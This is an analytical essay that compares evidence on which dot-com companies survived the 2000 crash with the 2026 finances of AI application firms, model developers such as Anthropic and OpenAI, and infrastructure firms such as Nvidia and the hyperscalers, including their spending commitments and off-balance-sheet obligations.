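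A short runway is dangerous when investors will not provide more money. Investors promised $15.1 billion to venture funds for internet companies in the last quarter of 1999, but only $283 million in the third quarter of 2001, according to Goldfarb and colleagues. Internet companies backed by venture capital were still going public in the middle of 2000, but none did in the last quarter of that year. Companies that had planned to raise money every year therefore had only a few months to change their plans.

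Even a successful share sale could bring a company less than the announced amount. The marketing firm MyPoints had about four months of cash left when it announced plans to sell $185 million of shares. But Willoughby found that insiders owned 40% of those shares, so about $74 million would have gone to them rather than to the company.

A public warning could make it even harder for a company to raise money. On the day the list appeared, shares in CDNow fell by almost 17%, drkoop.com by nearly 16% and Secure Computing by 14%, according to Internet News' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention* (2000). The online grocer Streamline.com, which ranked 52nd, just outside the group of 51, received at least nine investment offers from strangers within days. Its founder called the terms "ridiculous", and the company was bankrupt by December. We can't tell how many companies failed partly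 because investors had read predictions of their failure.

Downside's *Deathwatch*, a website that automatically took data from companies' official filings, made similar forecasts. It gave each company a predicted "death date" when its cash would run out. The internet provider ZipLink closed one day after its death date of November 16, 2000. eToys went bankrupt a few weeks before its date of April 1, 2001, and PSINet failed about three months after its date.

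Such precise successes were rare. Downside expected 34 companies to run out of cash by the end of 2000. Its notes, last updated in June 2001, describe four of them as bankrupt or closed and five as bought or merged. The notes are incomplete, so the true number of failures was higher. Many of the rest borrowed money, sold parts of their business or found new investors. The site said only that when the cash runs out, "something bad for stockholders has to happen", which is a more reliable prediction than bankruptcy.

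Automation also produced some obvious mistakes. Downside gave Priceline a death date of March 18, 2001, because the travel company had written down an investment, which caused a large loss on paper but used no cash. VeriSign was probably on the list because of the cost of its acquisitions. Three other companies were shown with no cash, apparently because of errors in their filings.

Cockburn and Wagner tested the idea more systematically by dividing each company's operating loss by the cash and short-term investments it had held a quarter earlier. Companies with a high ratio were much more likely to fail, but no more likely to merge. This is the best evidence that runway mattered, since they also controlled for sales, age and other differences. However, they updated the ratio every quarter until a company left the exchange, so their result shows that investors could recognize a company in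 trouble shortly before it failed, but doesn't show that they could have done so at the market's peak.

### Patents, venture capital and the date of listing

Cockburn and Wagner mainly wanted to know whether patents helped companies survive. Only 151 of the 356 companies had applied for one, even though courts had recently made it easier to patent software and business methods. Their counts give roughly these results:

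| Outcome by March 2005 | Applied for a patent | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Still trading | 46% | 30% |
| Merged or sold | 32% | 43% |
| Removed from the exchange for business failure | 22% | 27% |

After adjusting for other differences, Cockburn and Wagner found that companies with at least one patent application left the exchange at a 34% lower rate than companies with none. But about two thirds of the gap in the table comes from mergers, which were not necessarily failures. Each additional application was linked to a 10% lower rate of merging and had no clear effect on business failure. The 34% figure therefore overstates how much counting patent applications would have helped an investor avoid bankruptcies.

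Patents on business methods, such as Amazon's patent on one-click buying, gave no clear advantage. Cockburn and Wagner also couldn't separate the effect of a patent's protection from that of the company's quality. A well-run company with a new product may be more likely both to seek a patent and to survive.

Venture capital was a still weaker guide to survival, although venture investors choose the companies they like best and give them money and advice. In Goldfarb and colleagues' sample, companies with venture capital closed at a 23% lower rate, but the difference could have been due to chance. The amount they raised made almost no difference. Half of the 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million closed, about the same share as in the whole sample.

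One explanation is that venture capital came with pressure to grow quickly, which canceled out its benefits. A venture fund may also close a company that makes a modest living for its founder but will never be worth much to investors. Goldfarb and colleagues couldn't rule this out, so venture capital may still have been useful. Their result does show that outsiders could tell little about whether a company would last from a famous backer or a large funding round.

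The date a company listed was more informative, and anyone could look it up. Cockburn and Wagner found that an extra 1,000 points on the Nasdaq before a company went public reduced its chance of survival by almost 30%. The index rose from about 2,000 in early 1998 to more than 5,000 in March 2000, so the difference between early and late listings was large. When share prices were high, investors bought new companies they would have rejected two years earlier. The late companies were also younger and had less time to become profitable before the money ran out.

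The type of business also mattered. About 28% of companies that provided services over the internet, including many retailers, failed by 2005, compared with 19% of companies that made ordinary computer software. The software companies were almost nine years old on average when they went public, while the service companies were less than five. The software companies also had much smaller operating losses, at about $0.5 million a quarter compared with $9.5 million.

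### Web traffic and overpriced shares

Few internet companies made a profit, so analysts often judged them by how many people visited their websites. In *A Rude Awakening*, Demers and Lev (2000) studied how investors used these visitor numbers before and after the first crash, in which an index of internet shares fell about 45% between February and May 2000.

Demers and Lev collected data on 84 companies that served consumers and summarized their traffic in three measures: how many people visited a site, how long they stayed and how often they came back. In both 1999 and 2000, shares cost more relative to sales when a site had more visitors or kept them longer, although some analysts had begun to say that traffic no longer mattered. These results show what investors believed, but Demers and Lev didn't test whether popular sites were more likely to survive.

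Goldfarb and colleagues give a little evidence on traffic after the crash. About 20% of the survivors with venture capital in their study ranked among the 100,000 most visited websites, compared with 15% of the other survivors. If "Get Big Fast" had worked, the gap should have been much larger, since the strategy aimed to attract a huge audience.

Demers and Lev also found that investors came to value marketing spending much less. In 1999, each extra dollar a company spent on marketing in a quarter was associated with about $41 of additional market value. By 2000 the figure was about $6, too small to distinguish from zero. A company that borrowed or sold shares to pay for advertising in 1999 could therefore expect its share price to rise, which made it easier to raise more money. When investors stopped rewarding this spending, the same company was left with large losses and a falling share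 price.

To test whether investors could also have predicted which shares would fall furthest, Demers and Lev built a model of what investors normally paid for a company with a given level of traffic, costs, cash and business partnerships. If the model implies that a company should be worth 60 times its quarterly sales and its shares trade at 90 times, the company is overvalued by 30 times quarterly sales compared with similar companies. Demers and Lev calculated this gap from prices at the end of February 2000 and compared it with how the shares had performed by the end of May.

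Companies that looked overvalued tended to fall further, but the link was weak. Across 48 companies, the correlation between overvaluation and the later change in the ratio of price to sales was –0.286, where 0 means no link and –1 a perfect inverse link. Overvaluation therefore explains only about 8% of the differences in how the companies ranked. After Demers and Lev adjusted for age, size and other factors, a link this strong could have arisen by chance about one time in twelve.

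Part of the link may also be automatic. If a share is unusually expensive for a few days in February for no lasting reason, the model will classify it as overvalued, and its price is likely to fall back even without a crash. And because the model compares internet companies only with each other, it couldn't have shown that nearly all of them were too expensive.

The time since a company had gone public predicted the fall much better. More recently listed companies lost more, which fits Cockburn and Wagner's finding about listings near the peak. Size made no clear difference, and neither did runway, the time a company's cash would last at its rate of spending. So runway helped predict which companies would eventually fail, but not whose shares would fall most in the first three months. The study ends in May 2000, before most of the failures.

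Losses varied widely between companies. Between the end of February and the end of May, the health website drkoop.com lost 86% of its market value, eToys lost 67%, Amazon lost 25% and the auction site eBay lost 13%. An investor with equal amounts of money in all four would have lost almost half of it. To do better, the investor would have needed to know in February to avoid drkoop.com and eToys.

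### Amazon and Cisco

Experts found it hard to identify the winners even after most of the damage was done. In December 2000, Mahajan, Srinivasan and Wind looked for successful companies among 48 online retailers for their paper *The Dot.com Retail Failures of 2000* (2002). Six had filed for bankruptcy, and another 15 had share prices below $1. The only winner they found was 1-800 Contacts, a contact lens seller whose share price had roughly doubled since it went public.

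Mahajan and colleagues had expected successful online retailers to share six traits, such as selling digital products and having many business partners. Three of the six didn't fit 1-800 Contacts. Because it was the only winner they could study, they couldn't tell which of its traits had helped it and which were accidental.

They may also have picked the wrong winner. They calculate that Amazon's shares had fallen 9% since the company went public in 1997, but they seem to have ignored three share splits, which had turned each original share into twelve. Even in the middle of the crash, someone who had bought one share for $18 in the public offering owned twelve worth about $16 each, or nearly $200 in total.

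Amazon had still been in danger. At the end of 1999 it had enough cash for ten months. Early in 2000 it raised $690 million by selling bonds that investors could later exchange for shares, which gave it enough cash for 21 months. Willoughby reported that Amazon had to offer unusually generous terms, and that a Lehman Brothers analyst already saw the market for such bonds closing to internet companies. Amazon might have raised much less, or nothing, if it had waited a few months.

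Comparing Amazon with eToys shows how much the new money mattered. The two companies were only four places apart in Pegasus's ranking, and eToys had enough cash for 11 months. But its shares had fallen from more than $80 to less than $12, and investors who had lost so much were unlikely to buy more. It went bankrupt a year later. The bonds were not the only difference, since Amazon also had much larger sales and sold many kinds of products.

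Raising money gave Amazon time to reduce its losses. By June 2000 it had cut costs while increasing sales, and its runway had grown to 35 months, according to The Register's *Dotcoms burn up cash less quickly* (2000). Downside still expected it to run out of cash on July 10, 2001. Instead, Amazon reported a small profit for the last quarter of that year, and 2003 was its first profitable full year.

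Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% and took about ten years to regain their old price, as Quartz reported in *From Pets.com to Amazon, 7 companies that died in the dot-com bubble* (2025). Anyone who relied on the share price in 2001 would have concluded that Amazon was failing while its business was becoming safer.

Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, was never in such danger. It earned $2.7 billion in the financial year that ended in July 2000 and had billions of dollars in cash. It lost about $1 billion the following year, when customers stopped ordering and it had to write off unsold equipment, but it could easily afford the loss. An investor who calculated Cisco's runway would have correctly identified it as one of the safest companies in the industry.

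Its shares fell almost as far as Amazon's and took far longer to recover:

| | Amazon | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Finances in early 2000 | Large losses, short of cash | Profitable, with plenty of cash |
| Highest share price | $113 (December 1999) | About $80 (March 2000) |
| Lowest share price | About $6 (2001) | Less than $9 (October 2002) |
| Fall | About 95% | About 89% |
| Time to regain the old price | About 10 years | More than 25 years |

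Cisco's shareholders would have recovered somewhat sooner if we included the dividends it began paying in 2011.

The problem was the price investors had paid. In March 2000 Cisco's shares cost more than 200 times a year's earnings. If investors later pay only 20 times earnings, the company's earnings per share must grow tenfold before the shares regain their old price. By 2007 Cisco's yearly profit had nearly tripled, but its shares still cost less than half their 2000 price. They closed above their old record in December 2025, when Cisco was earning about seven times as much per share as it had at the height of the boom.

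## Will application firms or model developers keep the profits from AI?

By December 2026, neither application firms nor model developers had shown that they could keep much of the profit from AI. Application firms spent roughly half of their AI revenue on direct costs, and they depend on suppliers that can also compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent model developers, both made an operating loss in the third quarter, although Anthropic's was small. The developers have also promised to spend far more than their customers have promised to pay.

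### Paying for someone else's model

Some investors expect application firms to fall first because these firms pay a model developer every time a customer uses the product, rivals can copy them, and the developers may start selling the same thing. In *The AI churn wave*, Poyar expects big platforms to absorb dozens of "wrappers", products that add little to another company's model. Poyar is analyst-in-residence at ChartMogul, which sells software for tracking subscriptions and so benefits when companies worry about losing customers. Model developers also benefit from the argument, because it implies that they will keep more of the profit.

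The cost of models is a significant but shrinking burden for application firms. Gross margin is the share of revenue a company keeps after the direct costs of delivering its product, such as payments for models. In December 2025 the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 300 executives, mostly at American companies with less than $100 million in revenue. Application firms reported gross margins on AI products of 33% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, and expected 45% in 2026, according to Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data*. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) later projected margins of 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027 across all AI products, including those of companies that also develop models. These projections may be too hopeful, since they come from the executives themselves.

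*Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?*, from the venture firm High Alpha, found much higher margins, with a median of 75% for companies built around AI and 80% for companies that had added AI to an existing product. The two surveys probably count direct costs differently, but both suggest that AI makes software more expensive to deliver.

Cheaper models won't necessarily protect application firms' margins, because usage can grow faster than prices fall. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month, and the application firm spends $30 of it on models and $20 on other direct costs, for a margin of 50%. The customer then switches from a chatbot to agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. If usage rises tenfold while the price of each unit falls by 80%, the model bill doubles to $60 and the margin drops to 20%. A tenfold rise is realistic, because ICONIQ's *AI Economics is a Design Problem* estimates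 that agents can use 5 to 30 times as much computing as a simple chat. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects the model cost of each agent task to rise more than fivefold through 2028, even though model prices are falling.

An application firm can protect its margin by charging customers for what they use. In ICONIQ's surveys, the share of companies that do so rose from 35% to 42% in six months. GitHub began charging this way for its programming assistant, Copilot, and Axios reports that heavy users were shocked by the bills. Customers who see the full cost may decide that AI isn't worth it. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI was saving them much less than they had projected, though most still planned to spend more.

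### How easily customers leave

If rivals can copy a product, customers should leave easily, so we can test this premise by measuring how much revenue companies keep from one year to the next. Suppose a firm's customers paid $1 million last year. This year some leave or cut back, reducing the total to $870,000, and others spend $130,000 more. Gross retention, which ignores the increases, is 87%, and net retention, which includes them, is 100%.

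SuccessCoaching reports that AI-native business software has gross retention of 87%, better than the software market as a whole, so customers aren't leaving quickly for rivals. But at 100% net retention, a firm can grow only by finding new customers. SuccessCoaching says revenue from existing customers isn't growing because firms charge for each employee who uses the software, and AI lets customers do the same work with fewer employees.

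High Alpha also found no sign of unusually low retention at AI-native companies, whose median matched that of companies that had added AI later. Poyar was more pessimistic after studying 3,500 software companies, concluding in the newsletter Growth Unhinged that AI has "a tourist problem", meaning that many people try a product and move on. But only about 200 of the companies were AI-native, and some of those sold consumer products, which people drop more readily than business software.

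Even among consumer apps, those that lose customers quickly can still earn more from each one. RevenueCat, which helps app makers manage subscriptions, found that AI apps lose subscribers at a 30% higher rate than other apps but earn $30.16 from each paying customer in the first year, compared with $21.37 for other apps. The extra $8.79 still has to cover the cost of the models. Retention also varies widely among AI apps, and many keep their subscribers about as well as other apps do.

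The venture firm a16z argues that investors should measure retention from a customer's third month, after hobbyists have left. If 1,000 people sign up, 500 remain after three months and 400 after a year, then ordinary retention is 40%, but a16z's measure gives 80%. The 80% figure is a better guide to how long the remaining customers will stay, but the 40% figure matters more if the firm paid for advertising or models to attract the 500 who left.

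### Suppliers that become rivals

Application firms that make programming software are the most at risk from the model developers that supply them. Windsurf made a programming tool that used Anthropic's models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to them, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. The purchase fell through. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its staff and paid about $2.4 billion to license its technology, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest. Customers could keep using the product, but Windsurf was no longer an independent company.

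Developers also need application firms as customers. OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, another programming tool, but later reversed the decision. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) lists the reversal among OpenAI's efforts to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. A developer that cuts off a large customer may send that customer's spending to a rival.

In early February 2026, investors sold software shares heavily after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork assistant handle legal and other office work. The sell-off showed that investors feared this threat, but it isn't evidence that customers had already left. It also hit established software and data companies, such as Thomson Reuters, not only young firms built on other companies' models. Many of these older companies have a different weakness because they charge per user. If a law firm needs eight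 people for work that used to take ten, a supplier that charges per user loses 20% of its revenue from that firm, even though the firm remains a customer.

About 14% of dot-com start-ups closed in an average year, so shutdowns of AI start-ups would show unusual weakness only if they were clearly more common than that. The blogger kunskap writes in *Everyone Survives the Correction, Except the People Who Built It* that venture investors had almost stopped funding simple wrappers by March 2026, but gives no source. If that is right, many of these firms could run out of money even if the stock market doesn't fall.

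### Cheaper models and lower fixed costs

One reason application firms might keep the profits is that they can choose their model suppliers. a16z, which invests in application firms, argues that they use several models at once and can move work to older ones as those get cheaper. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SaaStr, a publication for software founders, reports that open-source models had reached 40% of the application layer in ICONIQ's survey from the second quarter of 2026. The survey asked executives about their companies, so it doesn't measure how much of the difficult work these models do.

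Open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones in 2026, but by less than before. According to kunskap, the gap on one widely used test of knowledge and reasoning shrank from more than 20 percentage points in mid-2024 to less than one in May 2026. That figure probably understates the difference in ability, because a test stops separating good models once they all score highly. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, about eight months behind the leaders in overall ability. That lag matters for difficult programming, but much less for sorting customer emails.

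If an application firm spends $40 of every $100 in revenue on models and moves 70% of that work to a model that costs a tenth as much, its model bill drops to $14.80 and its gross margin rises by about 25 percentage points. But its rivals can make the same switch and pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. The firm can then keep its own savings only if something other than the model stops its customers from leaving.

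Some application firms could keep their customers because their software holds the customers' data and is built into how they work. kunskap's examples are Veeva, Toast and ServiceTitan, which sell software to drug companies, restaurants and repair businesses respectively. A restaurant that takes orders, pays staff and tracks supplies through Toast would have to change how it does all three if it left, whichever AI model Toast uses. This argument favors companies that had loyal customers before they added AI. Younger firms such as Harvey still have to show that lawyers would find it hard to switch.

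Application firms also have fewer fixed costs, which helps in a downturn. For example, a firm with $100 million in revenue, a $45 million model bill and $45 million in other costs earns $10 million. If it loses half its sales and pays for models by use, its model bill also falls by half, and it loses $17.5 million. If it had committed to the full $45 million in advance, it would lose $40 million. But the low cost of starting an application firm also makes it easy for new rivals to enter.

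### How fast the developers have grown

Model developers' sales are growing faster than application firms'. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which describes the securities filing that Anthropic updated on November 2. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same period, to $10 billion (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

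| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Operating margin without stock pay and some other costs | 15% | –109% |
| Money available | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | More than $130 billion |
| Future spending commitments | $895 billion | About $750 billion |

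The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because both companies also sell through cloud partners and record those sales differently. When a customer pays a partner $1, OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. This makes Anthropic's lead in revenue look larger than it is. The difference in operating losses is more reliable, because Anthropic subtracts the partner's share as a cost.

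News reports give OpenAI's loss as either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. JRJ's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that the smaller figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Excluding that pay, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. The total loss still grew because revenue rose faster than the loss per dollar fell.

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million, and Anthropic blamed it mainly on expensive computing that it had bought at short notice. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable and notes that it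 had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Existing customers may account for much of this growth. In June the data company PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's net retention at about 140%, which means customers who paid $1 million one year paid $1.4 million the next. The AI-native software firms in SuccessCoaching's figures had only 100%. PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic published any accounts, so the true figure could be quite different.

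The cost of competing also protects model developers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), or about 60% of its revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's sales would have had to spend six times its own revenue to match that. Large carmakers and tire makers had the same advantage.

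High costs keep out start-ups but not rich companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead might not last, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion to spend on AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Amazon released an open model called Ergo in December and that early users liked it.

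### Price cuts and short leads

Price cuts have already slowed the developers' revenue growth. Lower prices and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. Its revenue still grew by about $5.4 billion over that period. OpenAI's rebound in the third quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic can afford moderate price cuts if they attract enough extra use. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion to run its models for customers, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. That left 85 cents for research, staff and other costs. A 10% price cut would leave 75 cents for the same usage, so usage would have to grow 13% to make up the difference. Halving prices would leave 35 cents, so usage would have to grow about 2.4-fold.

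The 15 cents leaves out the share that cloud partners keep and the higher cost of serving extra usage when Anthropic has to buy computing at short notice. Each would raise the amount of new usage needed to make up for a price cut.

A technical lead lasted only a few months in 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic lost ground in the third quarter, partly because people disliked several of its new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, customers liked it, and by early November OpenAI seemed to be catching up. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 on November 17, and several early testers publicly criticized the model. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 had a 5.9% share of spending by customers who build on models, compared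 with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

Model developers could earn lasting profits even if each lead over their rivals is short. In Klepper's theory of shakeouts, the largest companies earn the most even though rivals soon copy each improvement. The theory fits AI only if developers can charge enough during each short lead to pay for the next model. Open-weight models make that harder because they limit what a developer can charge for any work that doesn't need the newest model.

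### Commitments that outlast a slowdown

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much customers use its models.

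Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services. By November, Anthropic's own commitments were about 83 times that amount. This comparison exaggerates the danger, since most customers will keep paying without a long contract. Still, Kahn reports that Anthropic is offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years.

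Anthropic can easily pay the first bills. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had more than twice that amount available even before it sold shares to the public in November. A year's revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due.

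Anthropic's ability to pay the remaining $825 billion is harder to judge. If the $825 billion fell due evenly over the following five years, Anthropic would need $165 billion a year for these commitments alone, about 2.4 times its current revenue. Revenue would pass that level in three quarters if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but if growth stopped, Anthropic would run short of money within a few years unless it could renegotiate.

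OpenAI's recent results show how suddenly growth can stop. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, then stayed flat for two months, at an annual rate of about $50 billion. That was about 20% below the company's forecast, Forlini reports. In October OpenAI had expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Huxiu. These rates are rough, because a company can calculate one by multiplying a single good month by twelve. OpenAI wouldn't say how it calculates its rate.

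OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has more than $130 billion in cash, a runway of about three years. But the internet grocer Webvan, which had also committed to a huge expansion, failed despite a long runway. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue.

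Investors have become more cautious. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). By early November it had raised about $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even the full $20 billion would last only about five months at the 2026 burn rate, so missing the target wouldn't cause an immediate crisis. Investor reluctance would be more serious if it lasted until 2028, when OpenAI may need far more money.

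OpenAI also has strengths, including more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users. Its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now account for more than half of its revenue. Advertising revenue has reached an annual rate of $3 billion, though that is only about 6% of the total. OpenAI says it is still in the "very early stages" of earning money from the technology.

### Firms that each argument leaves out

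People who predict that one layer will keep the profits often have money or a reputation tied to it. a16z defends application firms and owns shares in them. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing and owns part of it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon raised its valuation of that stake by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Emad Mostaque and Kai-Fu Lee, whom kunskap cites for the view that open models will undercut closed ones, both founded companies that released open models. They may all be right, but the financial accounts and retention figures deserve more weight than their forecasts.

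Most of these arguments also have exceptions. The blog kunskap gives personal estimates of the chance that each type of firm would survive a 40% fall in AI shares: 8% for simple wrappers, 55% for model developers, 78% for industry-specific software and 92% for hyperscalers. It also treats Harvey and Cursor as wrappers that became real products by building around the model. That may be true, but investors can't use the distinction to pick survivors if it becomes clear only after a firm has succeeded. By the original argument, Cursor should be among the most exposed firms, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supply it and compete with it.

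The case against model developers mostly doesn't apply to Google, which can pay for its models from other profits. Shay Boloor, a strategist at the research firm Futurum, told Axios in January that Google also runs its models more cheaply than anyone else (*The winners and losers of the changing AI trade*). The case applies much more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic as long as Anthropic stays close to breaking even, but both companies' commitments expose them to a long slowdown.

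Some investors expect the largest gains to go to companies that neither develop models nor sell AI applications. Haim Israel, a strategist at Bank of America, said in the same article that AI is about its uses across many industries, and suggested looking at older companies, such as Walmart, that use it to cut costs. If application firms and model developers keep undercutting each other's prices, Walmart could save money that both had expected to keep as profit. It would have to pass those savings on to shoppers only if other stores cut their prices too.

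## Which infrastructure firms could withstand a fall in AI spending?

Nvidia and the largest hyperscalers could probably keep operating through a deep fall in AI spending. Nvidia makes a very large profit on each chip, and the hyperscalers can cut their own spending and live on their other businesses. Oracle has much less room, and a neocloud with heavy debts could fail while its chips were still busy. A fall would reach each kind of firm differently:

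| Kind of firm | What it would lose | What it would still have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers, such as Nvidia | New orders | Suppliers, for parts ordered far ahead |
| Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft | Some cloud revenue | Leases, bonds and purchase contracts |
| Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave | Rental income, as contracts end or customers fail | Loans that paid for the chips |
| Data center builders and landlords | New projects, and tenants who leave | Construction loans |

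### Nvidia's profits and promises

Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Its production costs were about 25% of revenue, and its other operating costs were $9.2 billion. If revenue halved, production costs stayed at 25% of revenue and other operating costs didn't change, Nvidia would still make an operating profit of about $34 billion a quarter. It would probably have to cut prices as well, but even if its gross margin fell from about 75% to 60%, its operating profit would be more than $25 billion.

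The bigger danger is Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. At the third-quarter rate, these commitments would cover more than three years of production costs. Nvidia expects to use the supplies much faster because it forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in its next financial year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). If sales halved instead, the commitments would cover almost seven years, and many of the parts would be obsolete long before then. If Nvidia had to pay for a third of the supplies without using them, it would lose $130 billion, or nearly a year of the reduced profit.

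Nvidia also supports its customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter, about 52% of its revenue. Neoclouds, model developers and other businesses that buy for data centers spent another $47.5 billion. Sales to this second group almost tripled in a year and accounted for more than half of the growth in Nvidia's data center revenue. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) describes Nvidia's dilemma: hyperscalers can pay but are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's, while neoclouds have no chips of their own but many need Nvidia's financial help to buy. Croucher reports that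 Nvidia said in November it would be "disciplined and selective" about giving that help. This lowers its losses if a customer fails, but may also lower its sales.

### Why hyperscalers can wait

In its June 2026 annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion on AI between 2025 and the end of 2026 (opening chapter, *Progress and peril*, 2026). That spending is growing faster than their earnings, which helps explain why most American hyperscalers had negative free cash flow by November. According to Croucher, the ECB cited forecasts that the biggest technology firms' capital spending could reach a cumulative $5.5 trillion by 2030.

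Negative free cash flow is less alarming at a hyperscaler than at a start-up, because the hyperscaler can stop building. Suppose a company generates $180 billion a year in operating cash and spends $200 billion on data centers and chips, leaving free cash flow of minus $20 billion. If demand for AI drops, it may lose $20 billion of operating cash. But if it also halves its spending on data centers and chips, its free cash flow rises to $60 billion, while its suppliers lose $100 billion in orders.

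Each hyperscaler has a reason to keep spending while its rivals do. BIS thinks the spending race comes partly from a belief that only a few firms will end up with most of the market. Suppose AI will bring five firms $3 trillion in total. If each spends $500 billion, together they gain $500 billion. If each spends $700 billion to avoid falling behind, together they lose $500 billion, even though AI brings in as much as they expected. In the BIS model, the industry's surplus also shrinks as spending rises, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints.

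### Debts that don't appear as debt

A hyperscaler can also get a data center without borrowing for it, by signing a contract to use a building that another company will own. The owner borrows against the promised payments. The ECB calls such promises "debt-like in economic terms" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*), but American accounting rules don't require a company to record a lease as a liability until it starts using the asset.

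Meta is financing its $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a joint venture. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the rest. The venture sold bonds to pay for construction, and Meta will rent the finished site. Because Meta doesn't control the venture, the full debt stays off its balance sheet. The first lease term lasts only four years, but Meta has given the venture a residual value guarantee, which promises a payment, up to a limit, if Meta leaves early and the site has lost too much value.

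Several organizations tried to add up such obligations in 2026. Nikkei's *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* covers the fewest companies, while a *Wall Street Journal* count described by MacroMicro covers nine. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve first studied the subject closely in November.

| Who counted | Companies | Obligations off the balance sheet |
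|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $1.65 trillion |
| *Wall Street Journal* | The same five, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, SpaceX | More than $3 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | The same five, Nvidia, Broadcom | More than $3 trillion |
| European Central Bank | The same five, Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic | More than $4 trillion |

Anthropic may account for much of the gap between the two central banks' totals, since its commitments had reached about $895 billion by November. The Fed's total includes more than $1 trillion in leases that haven't started. The rest is residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses the goods.

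These commitments are less of a burden than the same amount of debt would be. The Fed adds up future payments without discounting them, though a payment due in 2040 is a much lighter burden than one due today. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 5% it is worth about $10.4 billion now. Companies may also never have to pay on some of the guarantees.

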